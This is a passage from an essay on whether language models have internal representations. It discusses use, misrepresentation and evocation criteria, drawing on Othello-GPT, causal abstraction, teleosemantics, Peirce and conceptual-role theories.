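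One test, causal sensitivity, requires later processing to respond to the internal relation itself. If neurons differed slightly in color, their shades might happen to mirror some pattern in the world, but no process in the brain responds to the shades. The other test, success relevance, requires the system to do better at its task because the internal relation matches the external one. Distances between states in a frog's brain might by chance mirror distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the brain responds to the distances between its own states, their match with the asteroids doesn't help the frog catch flies.

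Williams finds some evidence of causal sensitivity in language models. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) studied how models name capital cities and found that certain layers add a vector that turns a state leading to "Poland" into one leading to "Warsaw". When they added the same vector while the model processed other countries, it pushed "China" towards "Beijing" and "Somalia" towards "Mogadishu", as if the model were using a constant offset between countries and capitals. But often the capital rose in the model's ranking without becoming its answer, and in 37% of cases the vector had no effect.

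Success relevance is harder to establish for models trained only on text. Abdou and colleagues (2021) found that words for similar colors tend to produce similar activations in BERT and two related models, though the match is modest. But people also use words for similar colors in similar contexts, so the models may succeed because their states mirror these patterns of word use, with the match to color as a by-product. Success relevance also depends on the model's task. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" is wrong about the capital but correctly predicts what people write.

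A signal for grammatical number has only two values, so the only relation it can mirror is the difference between singular and plural. If structure is the only way to meet Ramsey's challenge, then this signal, the best-tested example of use in a language model, is probably not a representation. Shea avoids this conclusion by allowing a state to represent a feature through either an exploited correlation or an exploited structure, but this leaves Ramsey's question about simple signals open.

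### The board inside Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT is a small transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no description of the rules or the board. It offers a cleaner test because the structure in question is an 8-by-8 board. Two players take turns placing discs, and a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change color.

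In the original experiment by Li and colleagues (2023), as Yetman describes it, the model at its best made legal moves 99.99% of the time. Li and colleagues then trained it on games from which they had removed a quarter of the possible lines of play, and tested it on games that included those lines. It still made legal moves 99.98% of the time, so it cannot simply have memorized sequences.

Probes for the board gave different results depending on how researchers labeled the discs. Li and colleagues labeled squares as black, white or empty, and only nonlinear probes succeeded. Nanda and colleagues (2023) labeled them as "mine", "yours" or empty, relative to the player about to move, and a linear probe was enough. To see how this can happen, let *m* be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let *t* be +1 if black moves next and −1 if white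 does. The disc is black when *m* × *t* is +1 and white when it is −1. If the activations encode *m* and *t* along separate directions, a linear probe can read either one but not the disc's color, because no weighted sum of *m* and *t* equals their product.

To test whether the model uses this information, Nanda and colleagues added a vector to the residual stream at each layer to flip a square from "yours" to "mine" or the reverse. The model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, even though it had received the same list of moves. This is strong evidence that the model uses the information, though it doesn't always do so. Late in the game, the model often reached its predicted move before it had computed the board, probably because almost every empty square is a legal move by then.

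Millière and Buckner take these results to suggest that Othello-GPT passes both of Williams's tests. It seems to pass the test of success relevance, because whether a move is legal depends on the actual board. Causal sensitivity is less certain because, as Williams observes, changing particular activations does not by itself test for sensitivity to the relations between them. Flipping one square shows that the model uses its signal for that square. But the information about which squares lie in a line could be in the weights that process 64 separate signals, in which case the arrangement of those signals in activation space would not affect the model's output.

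Later research makes this alternative more plausible. Millière and Buckner cite two studies from 2024 suggesting that the model has no single, consistent procedure for working out the board. It seems to have learned a "bag of heuristics": many local rules, some of them in conflict, whose combined output is usually right. These findings count against the idea that the model has one coherent internal board that it consults like a map. They don't weaken the evidence that the model uses a board state, because a state produced by many local rules can still guide the next move. There is also no evidence that the model uses its board to play out possible futures before it moves.

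### Can any network implement any algorithm?

The experiments on number and on Othello each test one kind of state. Researchers often want to make the larger claim that a network implements a particular algorithm, with a state for each of the algorithm's variables. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes a common language for such claims. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if one can map the network's states to the algorithm's variables so that intervening on a state has an effect matching that of intervening on the corresponding variable.

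A simple algorithm for verb agreement has one internal variable, which records whether the subject is singular or plural. To test whether a network implements this algorithm, researchers run the algorithm on one sentence but give the variable the value it has for another. They then make the corresponding swap in the network's internal state and check whether the network produces the same verb as the algorithm. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the two verbs match.

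A variable need not correspond to particular units, so researchers usually train an alignment map *φ* that expresses the activations in new coordinates. They apply *φ* to the activations from both sentences, copy the coordinates assigned to the variable from one to the other, and use the inverse of *φ* to convert the result back into activations. Most studies use only linear maps, although the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity.

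Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without such a limit the test becomes trivial, because for any algorithm and any network that solve the same task, some map makes the algorithm an abstraction of the network. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that different inputs always produce different activations, that every layer can lead to every output, and that the network is large enough to hold each variable. These assumptions are roughly true of language models.

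The result holds because, if each input produces distinct activations, a sufficiently complicated map can act as a lookup table. For each possible swap, it can convert the mixed coordinates into an activation that leads to the output the algorithm requires. The map then carries out the algorithm, and the network only turns the resulting activation into an output.

The researchers also showed that such maps can be learned in practice, even for networks that cannot do the task, which the theorem does not cover. They used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm had one inner variable, which recorded the order of the names. With nonlinear maps, it matched language models with random weights 100% of the time. These models had learned nothing, so the match cannot be evidence that they used the order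 of the names.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects the theorem to an older dispute in philosophy. Hilary Putnam argued that, under a loose enough mapping, an ordinary rock implements every finite automaton, a simple kind of abstract computer. Many philosophers presumed that requiring the mapping to get causes and counterfactuals right would solve the problem. The theorem is a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's because its mappings must match the effects of interventions.

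Sutter and colleagues suggest restricting the map to linear ones where there is reason to think that the network encodes the relevant features linearly. In their largest model, which began to learn the name task around training step 3,000, the success of linear maps roughly followed the model's own performance, while a complex map was nearly perfect throughout. This makes the linear result seem more informative. But Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify preferring linear maps, and these maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task. Like linear probes, linear maps can miss features that a network encodes nonlinearly.

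Researchers can also restrict maps by how well they generalize. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, it failed. A map that describes how the network works should carry over to new names, so this is a useful check. The check depends on choosing the right kind of new input, because the same sort of map did generalize to new sentences with familiar names.

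*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can go wrong even in simple cases. In its example, a network has an extra neuron that doesn't affect the output, and the map uses a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls the verb's number. The same problem can arise in a version of the one-wire network where *u*₁ still signals number but *u*₂ records the subject's gender, as +3 for feminine and −3 for masculine. The state is (1, 3) for "the actresses" and (1, −3) for "the actors". Both subjects are plural, and the verb depends only on *u*₁.

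A swap along the direction (1, 1) replaces the part of the first state that lies along it with the corresponding part of the second. The dot product with (1, 1) is 4 for the first state and −2 for the second, so the swap subtracts 3 from each unit and leaves (−2, 0). The total is now negative, and the network writes "is". Both subjects are plural, but the swap has made the verb singular, as if the verb depended on gender. Copying *u*₂ alone would expose the error, because the verb would not change. That check is easy here because the verb depends on a single known unit. In a language model, researchers would first have to find out which parts of a direction the later layers respond to, which is what they were using the map to discover.

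## Being capable of error

A gun's firing pin meets the information and use criteria, but if it jams, we call it broken rather than mistaken. The error criterion is meant to exclude such cases by requiring that a representation could be wrong about the feature it represents.

Many philosophers think a representation must be capable of error because it presents the world as one way rather than another. In *Teleosemantics*, David Papineau says that every representation divides the possibilities into those that make it true and those that do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of a belief that today is sunny; a state that was true whatever the weather would not be that belief.

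Harding adds that the possibility of misrepresentation helps researchers explain a model's mistakes. Suppose BERT, trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical, wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suggests that it treated "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if BERT has a state that normally tracks parts of speech but has the wrong value here. If BERT's activations carried no information about parts of speech, the mistake would need a different explanation.

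### The frog, the fly and the bee

Error is hard to explain in terms of causes alone. Suppose a state *R* in a frog's brain makes the frog snap. Flies usually cause *R*, but occasionally a bee does. We would like to say that *R* represents flies and is wrong when a bee causes it.

If a state represented whatever can cause it, it could never be wrong. Suppose that both flies and bees can cause a certain state in a frog. That state would then represent "fly or bee", so a frog that snaps at a bee would have made no mistake. The same holds for any other apparent error, because whatever caused the state would be part of its content. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

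A state's most common cause doesn't always determine what the state represents. An animal that hides from hawks does well to hide from many harmless shadows too, because a single missed hawk could kill it. Its alarm state might be wrong nine times out of ten and still represent hawks. The use criterion doesn't settle what *R* represents either, since *R* triggers the same snap whichever insect causes it.

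*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue for interpretability researchers, describes the same problem in neural networks. Suppose a network has an activation vector for horses, and a picture of a cow at night also activates it. A researcher who lists the inputs that activate the vector may conclude that it stands for several unrelated things, but the list would be the same if the vector stood only for horses and was sometimes wrong.

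### Where a standard of correctness could come from

To count *R*'s response to the bee as an error, we need to distinguish what *R* is supposed to respond to from what it does respond to. Teleosemantic theories base this distinction on biological function. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped ancestral animals survive, and so explains why animals have hearts today. So pumping is the heart's function, and a heart that has stopped still has that function.

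Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske applied this idea to representation in the 1980s. Under Dretske's earlier definition, a state indicates a condition only if the condition is certain to hold whenever the state occurs, so a state cannot indicate something falsely. He then proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. A state can fail to perform its function, so it can be wrong about what it represents. If *R* helped ancestral frogs survive by carrying information about flies, then its function concerns flies, and it is in error when a bee triggers it. Nicholas Shea extends the approach to functions acquired by learning from feedback, so a system can have such functions without having evolved.

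Selection can distinguish "fly" from "bee" as the content of a frog's visual state, but it is less help in distinguishing "fly" from "small dark moving object" if the two nearly always went together for ancestral frogs. Theorists also disagree about which failures count as misrepresentation. If a black pellet rolls past a frog whose visual system works exactly as selection shaped it, some, including Karen Neander, would usually deny that the resulting state misrepresents anything.

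For artificial systems, the standard might instead come from people's intentions. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) defines a system's "deployment function" as whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. The function of a part of the system is then whatever it does to contribute to that purpose. If people use a chatbot to answer factual questions, and one of its states contributes by carrying information about geography, that state misrepresents when it fails to carry that information.

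An obvious objection is that engineers don't know what most parts of a neural network do, so they cannot intend those parts to do anything. The paper replies with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know this, but they wanted concrete that survived the sea, and the minerals had the function of forming these plates because doing so served that purpose.

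This account fits the aims of interpretability researchers, who usually want to know why a model fails at the job people now give it. But one model can have many users, so a state might be in error relative to one person's purpose and not another's. The account also cannot explain how representation arises in the first place, because it assumes there are already people whose intentions are about things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about any theory of original content that relies on designers' purposes.

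Landau and Keren take a different approach, emphasizing that a state's content depends partly on the downstream systems that use it and on what they are set up to do with it. A frog's snap achieves something only if it catches food, which counts against saying that the state triggering the snap represents every small dark object. In a language model, Harding counts an activation as incorrect if it leads later layers to treat the input as having a property it lacks.

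But we still need to know when the consumer has succeeded. Millikan again appeals to selection. A reader who commented on the online dialogue relies on predictions instead. On this view, the horse vector is wrong about the cow if it leads the system to expect a horse when someone shines a flashlight on the animal. Buckner proposed in 2021 that a state represents whatever it tends to get better at indicating through the system's own error correction. This is harder to apply to a language model whose weights no longer change, because any correction has to happen within the text it is processing.

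The philosopher Frances Egan doubts that there is a fact about content for such theories to find. On her deflationary account, a computational explanation specifies which mathematical function a mechanism computes. A device adds, for example, if we can map its physical states to numbers so that the states for 2 and 3 cause the state for 5. Contents such as "fly" or "edge" are a gloss that theorists add to connect the mathematics with the behavior they want to explain. A biologist interested in feeding might gloss *R* as "food", while one interested in vision might gloss it as "small moving object". *R* would be in error in different cases under the two glosses, and nothing in the frog makes either gloss the correct one.

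Egan's view avoids the disjunction problem by letting researchers choose among the candidate contents according to their explanatory interests. But this means a state can be wrong only relative to a description that someone finds useful. Harding's definitions are compatible with this view, because Harding stipulates the task and counts errors relative to it. The definitions leave open whether anything would determine the task if no researcher chose one.

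### Swampman and copied weights

The main test case for theories based on selection comes from Donald Davidson, who in 1987 imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a human. This duplicate, Swampman, has no ancestors and has never learned anything. If functions come only from history, his brain states have no functions, so they represent nothing and cannot be wrong. Many people find this hard to accept, since he would act exactly like someone with thoughts. Shea accepts that Swampman's states represent nothing when he first appears, but holds that they could acquire content once he began to learn from feedback.

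Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, imagine an untrained language model whose random weights happen to be identical to those of a fully trained model. They conclude that the untrained model's states represent nothing, because without a history there is no objective basis for counting some of its outputs as correct and others as incorrect. Further training could soon provide that basis.

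The two models would respond identically to every input, probe and intervention. If the trained model's states carry information about whether a subject is plural, the lucky model's states will too, as soon as it reads a sentence. So on this theory, examining a model's activations is never enough to establish that it has representations, because that also depends on how its weights came about.

Unlike the lucky model, a downloaded copy of a trained model has the weights it does because training produced those values in the original. Selection theories already allow descendants to inherit functions from their ancestors, so they can reasonably allow the copy to inherit functions from the original. On the theory based on deployment, even the lucky model's states would acquire functions as soon as people used it to answer questions.

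In another variation, a model is trained only to predict text but happens to end up with the same weights as a model that was also trained on human preferences. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the first model would lack any content that only preference training could provide. The same activation in response to the same question could then be an error in one model but not in the other.

### What training selects for

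On a selection theory, then, what a language model can be wrong about depends on what its training rewarded. In the first stage, the model is penalized at each position by

−log₂ *p*(next token | text so far)

where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a training text contains the false sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney". A model that gives "Sydney" a probability of 50% receives a penalty of 1 bit, while one that gives it 1% receives about 6.6 bits, even though the capital is Canberra. Training changes the weights to reduce the penalty, so it rewards the model for matching the text, whether or not the text is true.

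The main worry is that next-token prediction gives a model's states only functions that concern language. A state that tracks grammatical number could be wrong about the subject of a sentence, because getting the number right helps to predict the verb. But a state that leads the model to answer "Sydney" would be performing its function whenever "Sydney" is the likely next word, even if the answer is false. Millière and Buckner attribute this worry to Butlin (2021).

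Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that prediction is only the beginning. Developers then train chatbots further on human preferences. In their simplified example, judges compare pairs of answers and choose the more truthful one. A method called Direct Preference Optimization adjusts the weights to reduce

−log σ( *β* [ log *π*(*y*⁺)/*π*₀(*y*⁺) − log *π*(*y*⁻)/*π*₀(*y*⁻) ] )

Here *y*⁺ is the answer the judges preferred and *y*⁻ is the one they rejected. *π* is the probability the model now assigns to an answer, and *π*₀ is the probability it assigned before this training began. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and *β* controls how strongly the training keeps the model close to its earlier behavior. The penalty falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

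If this training rewards truthful answers, it reinforces internal states that help produce them. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, such states acquire a "world-involving" function, which is to carry information about the world outside the text. A model can often make things up and still have states whose function is to track the facts, just as a failing heart still has the function of pumping blood.

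Training only on text doesn't rule out the capacity for error in language models. They have no direct contact with most of what they write about, but most people who talk about enriched uranium have had no contact with it either. Both depend on a chain of testimony that leads back to someone who did. Nor does the concern in Grindrod (2024) rule it out, which is that it would be odd for a relatively marginal stage of training, which isn't the reason models are so capable, to determine whether they have content. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that capability and content are separate matters. Simple animals have states with content, and a system could produce impressive text without any.

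A more serious difficulty is that the formula includes only which answer the judges preferred, not whether it is true. If the judges share a misconception, the training rewards the model for agreeing with it. The disjunction problem then returns, because the states this training reinforces could have the function of tracking either what is true or what judges believe. A fly nourishes a frog whether or not anyone recognizes it as food, whereas a true answer earns a reward only if the judge prefers it. The reply to Butlin therefore works best where judges can reliably check the facts.

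In a later post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to a more direct route through robots, whose models are trained on combinations of images, language, body positions and actions. At least some of these models' internal states persist because they help the robot choose actions that bring about a certain outcome in the world.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that prediction alone can sometimes be enough. There are far more ways to describe a situation than situations, so a model can often predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the situation than by memorizing descriptions. They cite Othello-GPT, whose training on lists of moves led it to track the board, and they expect the argument to hold only in limited domains with similarly strict rules. But in Othello, the list of moves completely determines the position on the board, so a state that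 tracks the board also tracks a complicated property of the list, and nothing in the training distinguishes the two.

### Does a representation have to be able to misrepresent?

Yetman leaves the capacity for error out of his conditions for representation. Harding includes it, but as a building block for theories of representation rather than a strict necessary condition. They disagree about what representations explain. For Harding, correct representations help explain why a model succeeds at a task, and misrepresentations why it fails.

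Yetman objects that a representation's accuracy or inaccuracy explains nothing without the procedure that uses the representation. Someone with an accurate map of Toronto will reliably get lost if they always hold it upside down relative to the compass. A map that shows the highways correctly and everything else wrongly will serve a driver who never leaves the highways as well as a perfect map would. Accuracy is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for success. Yetman adds that knowledge cannot be wrong, since nobody can know something false, yet we still count it as a representational state.

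The map examples weaken Harding's reason for the criterion more than the criterion itself. The highway map is wrong about the other streets even if the driver never finds out, so it is capable of error, as Harding requires. The point about knowledge also weakens the criterion less than it seems to, because a person who knows that it is raining also believes it, and that belief could have been false, though it would not then have been knowledge.

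Dropping the criterion also has a drawback. The frog's state *R* carries the information that a fly or a bee is present, and the frog exploits this information in robust behavior directed at flies and bees. Yetman's conditions therefore allow *R* to represent "fly or bee", and nothing in them favors "fly". This fits his aims, because he wants to establish whether language models have representations and stays neutral on whether these concern only text or also the wider world. But we need a further standard to say that a model has represented a particular fact wrongly.

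### The correction test

Given such a standard, researchers can test whether a misrepresentation caused a particular mistake. Millière and Buckner describe a procedure based on Harding's definition:

1. Find an input on which the model makes an error, such as a plural verb after a singular subject.
2. Use a probe to check whether the relevant activation encodes the wrong value, here "plural".
3. Change the activation so that the probe reads "singular", leaving other information as it was.
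4. See whether the model now writes a singular verb.

If the verb changes, this is evidence, though not conclusive, that the model's internal state was wrong about the subject and caused the error. If the probe had already read "singular" in step 2, the error would more likely have come from something else, such as how later layers used the information.

Harding makes step 3 more precise. Let *g*(*h*) be the probability that a probe gives to the true label when it reads activation *h*. An intervention *a* corrects the activation if

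−log₂ *g*(*a*(*h*)) < −log₂ *g*(*h*)

for the same range of probes as in Harding's test for use, again without disturbing information about other properties. In the example of "waltzes", a probe might give "noun" a probability of 10% before the intervention and 80% after it. The quantity then falls from about 3.3 bits to 0.3. If BERT rejected the sentence because it misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb, it should now give a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical.

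The test presupposes a standard of correctness rather than supplying one, so even a firing pin can pass it. Suppose someone pulls the trigger, but the pin sticks and the gun doesn't fire. The pin is where it normally is when nobody has pulled the trigger, and pushing it forward makes the gun fire. The pin passes every step of the test, although we had no reason to think that it represented anything. Millière and Buckner accept this limitation and treat the test as a diagnostic that applies only once we have an independent theory of what the state is supposed to track.

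The researcher also needs a prior hypothesis about what the state represents. Suppose a model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are", and a probe reads "plural" from its activations. The state is wrong if it represents the number of the subject, "key", but correct if it represents the number of the nearest noun, "cabinets". In the second case, the mistake lies in using the state to choose the verb. Changing the state to "singular" could correct the verb in either case. Testing other sentences can show which noun the state normally tracks, but deciding whether the state represents that noun's number requires a theory of content. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that models' states could even have contents that match no human concept, because models learn under such unusual pressures.

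Finally, the repair has to work by correcting the information, not by forcing the answer. Pushing an activation close to the output towards "singular" may raise the probability of "is" whatever caused the original mistake. Researchers could check by applying the same push to errors where the probe already gives the right value. If the push also fixes those errors, the repairs are poor evidence that the model had misrepresented the subject.

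## Evoking other states

Under the evocation criterion, a state represents something only if it brings about further states concerning that thing. For example, seeing a friend's name on an envelope brings the friend to mind. A gun's firing pin carries information that the gun relies on and can even pass the correction test, but nothing similar happens in the gun when the pin moves.

### Peirce's interpretant

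The idea goes back to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who began publishing on signs in the 1860s. Peirce held that signification always involves a sign, an object and an interpretant, which is the effect the sign has on whoever interprets it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce's Theory of Signs*, a molehill is a sign, the mole is its object, and the interpretant is someone's understanding that a mole is around.

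The interpretant need not be a thought about the sign. Hookway (2011), in *The Pragmatic Maxim and the Proof of Pragmatism (3)*, gives the example of a rash that is a sign of measles. A person who sees it might think the patient has measles, or might simply move away to avoid infection. Either response concerns the measles as well as the rash. Peirce still counts something as a sign if nobody has interpreted it, as long as it could be interpreted.

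Conceptual-role theories make the related claim that a state has its content because of its place in a network of other states. Part of having the concept of a bachelor, for example, is being ready to infer "he is unmarried" from "he is a bachelor".

The strictness of the evocation criterion depends on whether the evoked state can be any state at all, must be a representation, or must be a mental state.

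### Any further state

If evoking any further state is enough to meet this criterion, every hidden layer of a language model meets it. Each layer of a transformer adds to the residual stream, so the stream after layer 10 helps to produce the stream after layer 11, even if the weights are random. O'Brien's *How Does Mind Matter?* follows the philosopher Barbara von Eckardt's reading of Peirce, on which an effect counts as an interpretation only if it brings the interpreter into an appropriate relationship with the object.

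Requiring the evoked state to carry information about the same thing hardly helps with transformers, because the residual stream is a running sum. If a value in the stream after layer 10 records whether the subject is plural, it will still be there after layer 11 unless some component cancels it. The unit *u*₂ in the "one-wire" network recorded whether the subject was plural but had no effect on the verb. If a later layer merely copied *u*₂, then *u*₂ would evoke a state carrying the same information and so meet the evocation criterion. The use criterion excludes *u*₂, so on this reading the evocation criterion is the weaker of the two, although supporters of the evocation criterion want it to be stronger.

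### A further representation

In Peirce's early theory, the interpretant is itself a sign of the same object. It therefore needs its own interpretant, which needs another, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the chain cannot end, because a last sign would have no interpretant and so would not be a sign. It then could not be the interpretant of the sign before it, so that one would not be a sign either, and the same would follow for every earlier sign in the chain.

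Consider a model with 32 layers. The state after layer 32 evokes no further activation in that pass, so it is not a representation. The state after layer 31 evokes only the state after layer 32, which is not a representation, so it is not one either. The same reasoning rules out every earlier layer, down to layer 1. Writing a token starts another pass, but the text eventually ends, and the argument then runs backward from the last token. Extending the chain to a reader's thoughts doesn't avoid this, because those end too.

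Infinite chains did not trouble Peirce, who already held that every thought about an object is shaped by an earlier thought about it. But a language model has finitely many layers and writes finitely many tokens, so it cannot produce an infinite chain.

A loop avoids this problem. If state *A* evokes state *B*, and *B* evokes *A*, the chain never ends even though there are only two states. The rule that every representation must evoke another representation holds if both states are representations. It also holds if neither is, because it applies only to representations. Two alarm bells that keep setting each other off form such a loop, so we need another criterion to determine whether the states in a loop represent anything.

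### Ending the chain in action

Peirce later looked for an interpretant that was not itself a sign. In a 1907 manuscript that Hookway analyzes, he considered four kinds of mental effect that could be general enough to interpret a concept: concepts, desires, expectations and habits. He ruled out concepts because they were what he was trying to explain, and he thought desires and expectations were general only through their connection with concepts. That left a change of habit, or "a modification of a person's tendencies toward action". Someone who hears that a stone is hard may think of various consequences, but the chain of interpretants can end when they become disposed not to try to cut it with a knife.

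Hookway gives a reason to treat this kind of understanding as basic. A person can recite the definition of "bachelor" without understanding it, but if they use the word successfully, that settles whether they understand it. Hookway also finds gaps in Peirce's argument. Peirce gives no reason to think that his list of four is complete, and he barely explains why every concept must have an interpretant that ends the chain. He also doesn't rule out habits of inference that have no connection with action.

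It is unclear whether a language model can form habits in Peirce's sense. He distinguished habits from mere dispositions because people acquire habits through repetition and can partly control them. A model's weights stay fixed while it answers a question, so reading a sentence gives it no lasting habit. But the sentence can change how the model would respond to many later questions in the same conversation. O'Brien's account of mental representation allows a change like this to count as interpretation, because it explains interpretation in terms of changes in the subject's dispositions to behave.

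If a change in dispositions is enough, the regress stops. But a state then meets the evocation criterion if it affects what the system is ready to do about the object, which is close to Yetman's requirement that a system exploit information in robust behavior. This makes the evocation criterion a version of the use criterion, and a state no longer needs any role in thought to meet it.

### Defining the whole network at once

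Conceptual-role theorists have another way to stop the regress. They can define all the states in a network together, using a technique that the philosopher David Lewis set out in the early 1970s. Suppose we want to define a person's belief that it is raining and their belief that the street is wet. We first describe how the two states relate to each other and to the world, using variables in place of their names: the sight of rain causes *x*, *x* brings about *y*, and *y* leads the person to put on boots. If *T*(*x*, *y*) is this whole description, then

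*s* is the rain belief if and only if there are states *x* and *y* such that *T*(*x*, *y*) and *s* = *x*

The right-hand side doesn't mention beliefs or representations, so the definition isn't circular, and no chain of interpretants has to continue forever.

*T* must include the sight of rain and the putting on of boots. If it contained only the claim that *x* causes *y*, any cause and its effect would fit, including the movements of a trigger and a firing pin. According to Millière and Buckner, the philosopher Ned Block's version of the theory required conceptual roles to mediate between sensory inputs and behavior, and language models, whose inputs and outputs are text, have neither in any straightforward sense.

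Piantadosi and Hill (2022) think that text is enough to learn meanings. "Justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful although they have no clear referents, and people's writing contains a lot of evidence about how such concepts relate to others. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, calls these relations between pieces of text inferential semantics, as distinct from referential semantics, which relates text to the world. Søgaard argues that language models must have inferential semantics because they are too small to memorize all their training text, yet can handle text they have never seen. For instance, to infer that someone who bought a car bought a vehicle, a model must have learned that cars are vehicles.

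This is a good argument that models contain a network of conceptual relations, but it is less clear that the states in the network evoke one another. Søgaard allows that a database such as WordNet, which records that a car is a kind of vehicle, can count as a network of this kind if it covers enough everyday concepts. But a database can store these relations without any entry evoking another.

Conceptual-role theories also face the problem of holism. If a state's content depends on its place in the whole network, changing any part of the network could change the content of every state. If a model learned that Pluto is not a planet, the contents of its states for "planet", "moon" and even "telescope" might all change. A theorist could require only that states with similar contents have similar roles, but would then have to say which differences in role matter.

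Solving the problem of holism would not settle whether a conceptual role is a kind of content or only helps to determine content. Millière and Buckner note that Block himself raised this question. Lewis's technique identifies the state that plays a given role, but we still need a reason to think that playing the role amounts to representing something.

### A further mental state

Peirce often defined the interpretant as an effect on a person, which suggests that the evoked state must be mental. This makes sense for maps, words and other public signs. *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?* (Müller, 2007) describes a "Weather Rock" that hangs from a tree outside an Australian club. According to a notice, a wet rock means rain and a swinging rock means wind. The rock can represent the weather for people who read it this way.

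But people's thoughts are representations too, so this reading has the same limitation as theories based on designers' purposes. Putting the interpreter inside the head doesn't solve the problem, because we would then have to explain how the inner interpreter's states represent anything. O'Brien therefore accepts thoughts as the interpretation of a painting or a map, but rejects them as an explanation of mental representation.

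On this reading, the experiments on language models are irrelevant until we know whether a model has a mind. Someone who thinks that models have no mental states must conclude that their activations represent nothing, whatever researchers find with probes and interventions. This makes it a poor criterion for anyone who wants to use evidence about representations to learn whether models have minds.

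Rupert (2018), in *Representation and mental representation*, defines "mental" without first assuming a mind. A state is a mental representation if it plays a role in an architecture whose interacting parts explain intelligent behavior, helps to guide behavior concerning the things it represents, and has this role because of distinctively cognitive kinds of processing. Rupert's examples of such processing include backpropagation, which calculates how each weight in a neural network contributed to an error so that training can adjust it. Developers train language models with backpropagation, so some of the models' states may well qualify. But on this account, a state is mental because of the system it belongs to and its role there, whether or not it evokes another mental state.

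### Association and inference

One state can evoke another with or without an inference. The word "salt" may simply make someone think of pepper, but someone who learns that all metals conduct electricity and that copper is a metal may infer that copper conducts electricity.

*How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) draws on an account of this difference by the philosophers Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum. In an associative transition, one mental state activates another through a stored link, with no rule in between. The link can be stronger in one direction, as when "mango" calls up "fruit" more readily than "fruit" calls up "mango". The link also has no content of its own, so someone might think of lawyers whenever they hear "unscrupulous" without believing that lawyers are unscrupulous.

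Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum call the simplest kind of inference a bare inferential transition. The states involved must have a language-like structure, and a rule built into the system must take it from one to the other because of that structure, with nothing else intervening. One such rule is

*F*(*a*); if *F*(*a*), then *G*(*a*); therefore *G*(*a*)

The rule works the same way whether *a* is a piece of copper or a chair. Having sentence-like states is not enough, since one sentence-like thought could trigger another by association. The thinker need not be aware of the rule, although the philosopher Paul Boghossian sets a higher standard, requiring the thinker to take the premises to support the conclusion. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also allow that a system can have a built-in rule that it seldom follows, because other factors can cause errors.

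Cameron Buckner rejects such a sharp division. He describes lions that do not usually hunt giraffes but have learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed cannot kick them. A lioness who sees a giraffe there judges that the situation resembles earlier ones and attacks. She responds flexibly to an animal that would be dangerous elsewhere, without applying a formal rule. Buckner counts this as inference, which he regards as a refined form of association.

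### Do language models think only by association?

Gottlieb and colleagues argue that if language models think, they probably think only by association. They assume for the sake of argument that models have mental states that represent the world, so their conclusion is not evidence that models have such states.

They test a transition by asking what can change it. Someone who vomits after eating lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, may feel sick whenever they smell it. Learning that the fish had been poisoned won't remove the association, even though the lutefisk itself was not to blame. Extinction and counterconditioning can. Extinction repeatedly presents the first thing without the second, as when a dog stops salivating at a bell after hearing it many times without getting food. Counterconditioning attaches an opposite value to the association, for example by punishing a response that used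 to bring a reward.

The argument has two premises:

1. If extinction or counterconditioning can directly change a transition, and reasons cannot, the transition is probably associative.
2. Extinction and counterconditioning can directly change a language model's transitions, and reasons cannot.

To support the second premise, Gottlieb and colleagues go through four ways to change what a model does:

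- Further training on text is a form of extinction. A toy model trained only on "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will always follow "sleep" with "furiously". If it then trains on Wikipedia, where the two words rarely occur together, it will stop.
- Training on human ratings is a form of counterconditioning. If a model tells users "that's a stupid question" and raters give this a low score, training makes the response less likely. The model need not feel anything, because the score only has to discourage the behavior.
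- Adjusting settings does not change transitions directly. Raising the temperature, for example, makes the choice of tokens more random. This is like stimulating a brain with electrodes, which could disrupt associations and inferences alike.
- Chatting gives the model what look like reasons, so it is the hardest case for the argument.

A model that reads the pairs 1 → 3, 2 → 5 and 3 → 7 can match 4 with 9, as if it had found the rule *y* = 2*x* + 1. Gottlieb and colleagues grant that this looks like real learning and not much like association, but they deny that the model is responding to reasons. A person acts for a reason only if they believe it. If a model has standing beliefs, these are presumably stored in its weights, and chatting doesn't change the weights. They conclude that a message cannot become a belief, or therefore the model's reason for anything.

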